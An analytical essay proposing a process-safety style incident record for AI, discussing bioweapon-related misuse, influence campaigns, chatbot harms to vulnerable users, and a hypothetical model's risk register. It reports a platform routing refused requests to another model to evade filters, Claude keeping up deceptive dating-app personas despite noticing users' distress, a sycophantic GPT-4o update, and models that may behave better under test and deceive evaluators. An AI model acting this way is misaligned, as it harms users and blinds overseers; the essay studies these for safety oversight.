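In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came from a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to send refused requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

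A second researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with study planning and data analysis. In the other three cases, on poxviruses, venoms and toxins, the filters let the work through, largely as designed.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Evading access limits was a precursor because it removed a barrier. The research itself was not an incident, and nobody has shown that it was a near miss.

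News coverage made the cases sound more clear-cut. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO said Anthropic had blocked "bad actors", including some doing research that could have led to biological weapons. A database built from news stories might therefore record five foiled plots.

The lack of an attack so far has at least three possible explanations: the warning was a false alarm, the safeguards worked, or the danger has not arrived yet. We would expect to see no attacks yet in all three cases, so their absence alone does not show which explanation is right.

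The absence of a biological attack between July 2023 and December 2026 is weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. For a rough calculation, suppose that without AI such an attack would happen once every 20 years on average. The chance of no attack in that period would be 84% at that rate, 71% if AI had doubled the rate, and still 18% if AI had increased it tenfold.

Most models available during that time were also too weak for the warning to apply. Anthropic first put a model under its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025. Even with a tenfold increase, the chance of no attack since then would be 46%.

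Other evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If the safeguards were preventing attacks, company records should include blocked requests from people who clearly meant to cause harm. Anthropic's five cases do not provide this evidence. If the warning was a false alarm, even people using models without safeguards should gain little, as novices did with mid-2025 models in the laboratory. If the danger has yet to arrive, people should gain more in trials with newer models.

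The platform's switch to another company's model also weakens the claim that safeguards prevented attacks. One developer's safeguards cannot explain the absence of attacks if a would-be attacker can get equally good help elsewhere. The difficulty of laboratory work or a shortage of people who want to attack would then be a better explanation.

### Influence campaigns

In February 2019, OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-2, its text-writing model, to produce misleading news articles and impersonate others online. It withheld the full version partly for this reason, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

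More than five years passed between the warning and OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the company's first detailed account of such campaigns. OpenAI closed the accounts involved and found that its services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce more content and better translations but could not solve the main problem, which was getting that content in front of people credibly.

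Investigators often measure an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category 1 covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table lists four operations that Anthropic rated in 2026 and one that OpenAI rated.

| Operation | What AI helped to produce | How it spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and linked social media accounts | 2 |
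| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, and fake news | Several platforms, with no sign of reaching real communities | 2 |
| Party-political fake news in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Video channels on several platforms | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
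| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, with some fake documents | News outlets, according to the operators | 5 |

The French network wrote thousands of articles and reached almost nobody, while the operation in the Central African Republic reached people every day because it had a radio station. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly describes scams and influence operations that all used AI-generated content but had very different results.

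The Latin American operation is the most important test because it spread the furthest. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers this campaign and an Iranian one. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Latin American campaign was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

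AI-written propaganda seems to have contributed little to that reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that people in Latin America did much of the published research themselves, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

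The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The campaign's AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

Reach is also different from influence. The World Internet Conference cites a fake video, released before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed the video after complaints, and Connolly won. A rating on the Breakout Scale would measure how far the video spread, but not whether it changed anyone's vote.

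The original warning was right that people would use AI to write fake news in bulk, but it has so far been wrong about the size of the effect, at least in the campaigns that companies have caught. The most successful campaigns may be undetected or run on models outside any company's control.

Tests of persuasion would not have given much warning of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. OpenAI listed persuasion among the risks in its first safety framework, in December 2023, but stopped tracking it as a category in April 2025. Eighteen months later, it reported its first Category 5 campaign. Continued tracking would probably have given no warning of that campaign, because it depended on a front organisation and its unwitting staff.

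### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company says that it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and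 wants to work with the states.

These are allegations. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the Florida family's case in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Causation is hard to establish in such cases because people in crisis may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons that put them at risk.

In May 2025 OpenAI said that an update to its GPT-4o model, which it had withdrawn within days, had made ChatGPT so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company admitted that it had no specific test for this behaviour when it decided to release the update. In August 2025 it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Both admissions describe weakened barriers to harm, though neither proves that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

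The safety framework OpenAI adopted in December 2023 tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own. Persuasion came closest to the harm described in the lawsuits. But OpenAI tested GPT-4o for persuasion by measuring how far it could shift people's political opinions, which is little help in predicting what happens when a lonely or delusional person talks to a chatbot for months.

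A chatbot needs little ability to agree with a delusion. The danger depends on how it tends to respond, and a more capable model could respond better or worse. A capability threshold would therefore have missed it even if testers had measured ability perfectly.

Others had warned of the harm before it occurred, though none of the warnings took the form of a capability threshold. In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, asked in a journal article whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. When OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-4o in August 2024, it identified emotional reliance as a subject for further study.

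Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese company's network of dating apps on which Claude played most of the people, a case that does not depend on allegations in court. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users revealed serious illness or acute distress. Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

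The apps needed little more than an ability to play a role convincingly, which is also useful in games and language lessons. No one could tell from a single conversation that the operator was deceiving the user for money, so testing the model alone probably would not have uncovered the scheme.

### The four cases compared

| Outcome | Danger | First prominent warning | First well-documented serious harm | Time between them | Did the harm match the warning? |
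|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning followed by harm | Cyberattacks | May 2024, UK tests of hacking ability | August 2025, extortion of at least 17 organisations | 15 months | Partly. Attacks increased, but mostly through old weaknesses |
| Warning without harm so far | Biological weapons | July 2023, Amodei's testimony | None known | 40 months and counting | Not yet known |
| Warning followed by limited harm | Influence campaigns | February 2019, GPT-2 | Campaigns documented in May 2024, with wide reach first reported in October 2026 | Over 5 years to documented use, over 7 to wide reach | Partly. Bulk fake news appeared but seldom reached many people |
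| Harm without a capability warning | Vulnerable users | None from capability tests, though a psychiatrist raised the danger in August 2023 | Alleged in lawsuits, beginning with a death in February 2024 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Four cases cannot show how reliable capability warnings are. Only one of the three dangers with a capability warning has clearly led to serious harm. Even if these three were a random sample, the share of all warnings that come true could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and the sample is not random because people remember the warnings that attracted attention.

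The table also has no row for dangers that nobody warned about and that never happened. There may be thousands of these, but nobody keeps a list, so nobody can say how much more likely harm is after a warning than without one.

The date from which to count the warning is also open to argument. Counting from the 2018 forecast would give more than seven years' notice of the cyberattacks, while counting from Anthropic's statement in autumn 2025 would give none. Someone could therefore pick a date to defend capability tracking or to dismiss it.

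### What exposure and barriers explain

Capability helps explain why AI agents began breaking into computer systems in 2025. Models that struggled with student exercises a year earlier could hardly have done most of the work in an espionage campaign. Capability is less useful for explaining which models people misused.

All the cyberattacks in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. A register that ranked Anthropic's models by hacking ability alone would therefore have put the models with no known attacks at the top. Some misuse of those models may have escaped detection, but the safeguards are the most likely reason for the difference.

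Exposure can also change while capability stays the same. Swiss officials found that the number of AI attack tools publicly accessible online nearly doubled between October and late November 2026. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI systems to work together rather than for their technical skill.

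Before any particular attack, a record could include how many tools are available and how people combine them. Nobody has yet shown that either measure predicts attacks. The Swiss figure appeared alongside news of the first five cases, so it was not an advance warning of them.

An influence campaign's reach depended on how it distributed its text, which an AI developer cannot measure by testing a model. Ordinary text published through a radio station or a respected-looking research centre found an audience that thousands of articles on unknown websites never did.

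For chatbots, the number of users matters most. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is one or two people in every 1,000, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. Many of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and the estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT helped or harmed.

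## How a process-safety record for AI could be built

Exposure and barriers explained misuse at least as well as capability did, so a useful record would show all three separately from the count of harmful events. No public AI database does this, but several researchers have proposed parts of such a record.

### Four levels between a capability and a harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, sort possible reports into four levels. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, such as a model's ability to write attack code. It becomes a situation once the system is somewhere it could do that harm, for example when the developer releases it to the public. The third level is a near miss, such as a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads, and the fourth is a harm event.

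Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harm events. They call hazards and situations "issues" because these are conditions rather than events. In chemical-plant terms, a situation is a hazard with some exposure.

Testers can find an issue before it hurts anyone, while users and victims are more likely to notice an incident. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that issues may need a separate reporting channel, and warn that too many issue reports could overwhelm the system.

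Their advice draws on nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare. They considered the oil and chemical industries but left them out. They looked for common and well-regarded practices, and did not measure which reporting systems prevented the most harm. The four levels are a sensible way to sort reports, but nobody has shown that using them prevents accidents.

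### When a capability finding becomes an event

The discovery that a safety argument was wrong can be dated, unlike a capability. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a rule that would count such discoveries without counting capabilities. Before releasing a leading model, its developer would write a national security case. Like other safety cases, this is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours.

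In Ortega's example, a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure. After release, the developer finds the model guiding someone through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event even if the attack causes no power outage.

Ortega's proposal covers only models in public use, and his example is a case of misuse, but a new test of a released model could also weaken a claim. Suppose two developers learn from new tests that their models can break into a practice network. One had argued that its model was too weak to do this, so it must report the finding. The other had assumed its model could do it and argued that filters would keep criminals from using the ability, so its argument still stands and it has nothing to report. If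 someone later finds a way past those filters, the second developer must report that, even though the model's capability has not changed.

This rule also prevents repeated tests from inflating the count. If ten laboratories confirm that the first model can break into the network, the first result refutes the developer's claim. Once the developer withdraws that claim, the other nine results add nothing to the count because there is no claim left for them to weaken.

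Ortega's main argument for the rule is that it is clearer than the OECD's definition, which depends on whether an event could plausibly lead to harm. For example, a developer's staff may not know enough about water treatment to judge whether an attack on a plant could be serious. Nuclear operators have a list of what to report. In 2024 the operator of a Connecticut plant told the regulator that its secondary containment, which helps to hold in radioactive material if the core melts, had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign that the core would melt.

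Developers could avoid reporting by making few claims. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But claims this broad bring back much of the vagueness he wants to remove, and he does not say how strong the evidence must be before it weakens a claim. Claims with numbers would work better. If a developer claims that its filter stops 99.9% of requests for attack code, a test can show whether that is still true.

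Some safety engineers have doubts about the format. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the phrase "national security safety case", which Ortega uses, because engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate. They also complain that safety cases for AI concentrate on the decision to release a model, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a case from early development until the system goes out of use. The second criticism matters more for a record, because claims about a model can become false long after its release.

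### Checking the assumptions behind safety

Under Ortega's rule, a developer reports a false claim once an event exposes it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that companies look for false assumptions on a schedule. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or become dangerously weak. For each indicator, the company writes down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Planning the response in advance makes it harder to explain away a warning.

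One of her examples is the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that released a toxic gas in 1984. The plant was supposed to keep the chemical refrigerated at a safe temperature. Its managers turned the refrigeration off, probably to save money, and the plant raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it raised a capability threshold because its new model had reached the old one.

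Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She would not estimate how likely it is to fail, because probability estimates for new technology can be badly wrong. For example, Boeing assumed that one type of battery failure on its 787 airliner would happen once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the expected rate.

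Leveson's plausibility test conflicts with the practice of the US nuclear regulator, which scores precursors by probability. Her test is a good way to decide what to watch, since it stops a company from dismissing a danger with a made-up probability. It is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because almost any barrier could plausibly fail. She would rank indicators by hazard severity, but that gives a strong barrier the same priority as a weak one if both guard against the same disaster. The people keeping a record could use plausibility to decide what to include, then rank the entries by measured failure rates where these exist.

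Other researchers tried a related method at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. This shows that the method finds signs experienced people consider useful, but not that those signs predict accidents.

### Events that cannot wait for harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines which events need an international response. It uses eight criteria to sort events into those to escalate, those that warrant only an alert, and those to discard. Three kinds of event trigger escalation even if nobody has suffered harm: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that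 countries must report any case of smallpox.

The criteria also group small events that share a cause. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate as minor or moderate harm, but Gomez and colleagues assess the images together.

In a trial of the criteria on ten cases, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was small, but criminals could have done much more harm with the same access. An alleged plot to make the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

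Ten chosen cases cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce among thousands of ordinary reports. Some results also depended on judgement. The cases involving the Grok images and the psychological harm linked to chatbots were both escalated because of their severity, although neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that if some chatbot users are in distress every week, a rule that escalates whenever there is harm will always be escalating. They suggest following the example of banks, which tolerate a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. For AI, this would first require agreed definitions of harm and regular data from developers.

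### A register of hazards

These proposals could work together in a record that links a register of hazards, much like the hazard logs that Feakins and colleagues describe in other industries, to a count of events. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), reporting incidents can limit further harm and expose weak controls but does not prevent hazards in advance, so the count is not enough on its own.

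The register would list any hazard that could plausibly lead to severe harm if every barrier were gone. Hazards would include a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, since a chatbot needs little ability to encourage a delusion. Further tests of a hazard would update its entry rather than add a new one. An entry would close only when nobody could run the model any more.

Here is an entry for an invented model called Heron. All the details are illustrative.

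| Part of the entry | Heron's ability to write and use attack code |
|---|---|
| Level of ability | Breaks into 20% of practice networks, using the best agent software available in January |
| Exposure | 10 million users, all on the developer's own servers |
| Barrier | A filter that lets through 1 request for attack code in 1,000 |
| Claims in the safety case | Heron can break into no more than 30% of practice networks, and the filter lets through no more than 1 request in 800 |
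| Next check | Test the filter on 1 September |
| Action if a claim fails | Tell the regulator within 24 hours and start work on a stronger filter |

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot fill in every entry alone, because it often does not know where customers will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stress in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. An AI developer could record its model's abilities, and each company that builds a product on the model could add its own users and barriers.

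### A count of events in four tiers

The second part of the record would adapt the four tiers that the oil and chemical industries use. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Tier | Example | What qualifies | What to divide by | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe harm | Criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | A death or serious injury, the loss of an essential service for a day, or at least $1 million in losses | Billions of conversations, or millions of hours of work by AI agents | The public |
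| 2. Lesser harm | A scammer uses a model to cheat a pensioner out of $20,000 | An injury that needs treatment, losses of $10,000 to $1 million, or a rise in widespread minor harm above an agreed level | The same as Tier 1 | The regulator sees each report, and the public sees totals |
| 3. Demands on safeguards and failures of them | A filter blocks a determined attempt to get attack code, or an update switches the filter off | An attempt that a reviewer confirms was serious, a barrier failure, or any event that weakens a claim in the safety case | Requests, for demands, and attempts, for failures | The regulator, and other developers without names |
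| 4. Lapses in management | A test of the filter is six weeks late | Any safety task past its due date | Safety tasks due | The company and its auditors |

Most entries would probably be in Tier 3. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A single total would therefore mostly count harmless events.

Tier 3 needs separate columns for demands, which are attempts to misuse the model, and failures, which are attempts its safeguards didn't stop. More demands mean more people are trying to misuse the model, while a rise in failures per demand means its safeguards are getting weaker. Dividing failures by all conversations would be misleading, because the rate would fall whenever more people used the model for harmless tasks such as finding recipes.

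Chemical companies keep their lower two tiers for internal use, but an AI regulator needs to see Tier 3 because a trick that defeats one company's filter may also work on another's. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends treating near misses as data about the health of a deployed system rather than as isolated user anecdotes. Tier 4 could stay with the company and its auditors, who can put a late test in context. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors judge whether a company has a culture of looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents.

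How urgently a company must report an event is separate from the event's tier. The theft of a model's weights would go in Tier 3 until somebody used them to cause harm, but the developer should report it at once. The same applies to the other two triggers that Gomez and colleagues use.

### Heron's year

The table covers one year of Heron. The last column shows what a database would add if it counted every finding and event together. All the numbers are illustrative.

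| Month | What happens | Change to the register | Added to the event count | Added to a single total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The developer releases Heron and lists three hazards | Three new entries | None | 3 |
| March | Four laboratories confirm that Heron can write attack code | More evidence for one entry | None | 4 |
| May | With new agent software, Heron breaks into 60% of practice networks | Ability raised from 20% to 60% | One in Tier 3, because the safety case claimed no more than 30% | 1 |
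| July | A faulty update switches off the attack-code filter for nine hours | Barrier marked as failed, then as restored | One in Tier 3 | 1 |
| August | The number of users triples to 30 million | Exposure raised | None | 0 |
| September | A criminal uses Heron to steal a clinic's records, which costs the clinic $400,000 | More evidence for one entry | One in Tier 2 | 1 |
| October | The test due on 1 September finally takes place, and the filter lets through 1 request in 500 | Barrier marked as weaker | One in Tier 4 for the delay and one in Tier 3 for the result | 2 |
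| November | Sixteen research groups publish tests of the same ability | More evidence for one entry | None | 16 |
| December | The developer installs a new filter that lets through 1 request in 5,000 | Barrier marked as stronger | None | 0 |

The single total for the year is 28 entries, with eight in the first half and 20 in the second. Only five are events: one in Tier 2, three in Tier 3 and one in Tier 4. The other 23 are findings about hazards already in the register or just entering it. Anyone who saw only the combined count would think that the danger had more than doubled and that November was by far the worst month.

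The register gives a better idea than the single total of how the danger changed. Multiplying Heron's ability by its number of users and the filter's failure rate gives a rough index of risk, if the share of users who are criminals and the damage per attack stay the same. With January set at 1, the index rises to 3 in May, 9 in August and 18 by October, then falls to 1.8 in December. The single total did not change in August, when the danger tripled, or in December, when it fell by 90%.

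The index leaves out the nine hours in July when the filter stopped nothing. The filter normally let through 1 harmful request in 1,000, so about as many got through in those nine hours as in 9,000 normal hours, or slightly more than a year. The event count treats this failure the same as the other two in Tier 3. Whoever keeps the record should score a failed barrier as the nuclear regulator does, by how long it was out of action and how much it had been blocking.

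Both parts of the record could supply data for the risk models that Touzet and colleagues recommend, which developers would keep updating with test results, incidents and red-team findings.

### Where the comparison with chemical plants is weakest

**Dangerous AI capabilities have no common unit.** A chemical plant can measure a leak in kilograms, but nobody can say how much attack code equals a given amount of help with a virus. The oil and chemical industries have a milder version of this problem. They set separate thresholds for each class of material and measure harm in injuries and money. An AI record could do the same for Tiers 1 and 2. Its hazards would still have no common scale, so the register could show that one ability had grown but could not combine several into a total. Psychological harm would be hard to measure even in the upper tiers, as the trial of the escalation criteria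 showed.

**Open-weight models.** A chemical site can leave the hazard register by getting rid of its chlorine, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, and it may never learn who has copied them or removed their safeguards. The register can still describe such a model as having unlimited exposure and no barrier that the developer controls. The event count would be much less complete, because the developer would no longer see attempts at misuse. Ortega leaves open-weight models out of his proposal but suggests that the company hosting one might report incidents. If a criminal runs a copy on their own computer, there is no such company, so the record would depend on victims and investigators.

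**Users who adapt.** Unlike corrosion in a valve, people trying to misuse a model look for weak points, share methods and try again. A filter can therefore become less effective over time, as Heron's did when it went from letting through 1 attempt in 1,000 in January to 1 in 500 by October. Each measurement of a barrier needs an expiry date. Past failure rates are also a poor guide to new kinds of attack, so testers should look for the worst plausible attack as well as the most common.

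A refinery may run the same equipment for decades, while an AI model may be obsolete within months, before it has had enough incidents to analyse. Barriers and managers often stay in place longer than models. A developer that uses the same filter for four models can combine their records to see how often the filter fails, as long as it checks that the filter works equally well on each. A new model should trigger a review of every claim in the safety case. Leveson calls this kind of planned trigger a signpost.

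**Models that behave differently when tested** are the hardest problem. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but a flat spare stays hidden until it is needed. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open for months without anyone knowing until there is an emergency.

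Engineers find hidden failures by testing equipment at regular intervals. This works because a valve behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model might behave better during a test. Developers sometimes put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise the tests and deceive more skilfully. According to the essay, such training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Recorded failures would then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

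A partial answer is to treat "the model behaves in use as it does in tests" as one of the assumptions to check. Developers could keep some tests out of training and compare the results with a sample of real conversations. A large difference would be a Tier 3 event. But this comparison would catch only fairly common behaviour. If reviewers read 30,000 conversations and found no deception, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 cases in a billion conversations. For rare behaviour that a model conceals, neither part of the record can offer much reassurance, so a low count should not be taken as evidence of safety.

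### What the record would cost

Reporting takes time, especially when several agencies want the same information in different forms. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 US federal agencies. A single point of contact would reduce this duplication. The US Coast Guard runs one for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency. Companies could also send a short first notice and add details later. Under the scheme for Heron, the developer would have sent the regulator four individual reports of failures or harm in a year, plus regular totals of blocked attempts.

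A detailed report of a failed safeguard could teach criminals how to defeat it. A regulator could instead publish the date, the kind of barrier and how long it was out of action, and hold back the method until developers have fixed the problem. But a method that still works on models whose weights are public may never be safe to release, so outsiders would have to trust the regulator's account of some of the most serious failures.

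Too many warnings can also hide the important ones. Just before the loss of *Columbia*, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 measures a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident. We can't tell from one programme whether the volume of data was to blame, since NASA may have measured the wrong things. Either way, a measure is of little use if nobody knows what to do when it changes, so each claim in the register would have a planned response. An entry would trigger an alert only when a claim failed, so most of Heron's 23 findings about hazards would not have triggered one.

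The most serious drawback is that companies may stop looking for problems. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. Companies also exploit gaps in the rules. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the key was stolen too. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

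Confidentiality encourages people to report incidents, but it may not be enough to persuade companies. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Yet when the US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be just as reluctant because they compete so closely. Gomez and colleagues add that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them, which supports making some reports compulsory.

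Fining a company for each failure it finds gives it a reason to find fewer. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems succeed at both punishment and learning, and suggest a separate system for each. For AI, the law could require reports of harm and of the most urgent events, while a separate agency that cannot fine companies could collect the other Tier 3 reports. The law could also set a minimum list of abilities to test and a date for each test. A developer that avoided looking for a dangerous ability would then have an overdue test in Tier 4, which its auditors would see.
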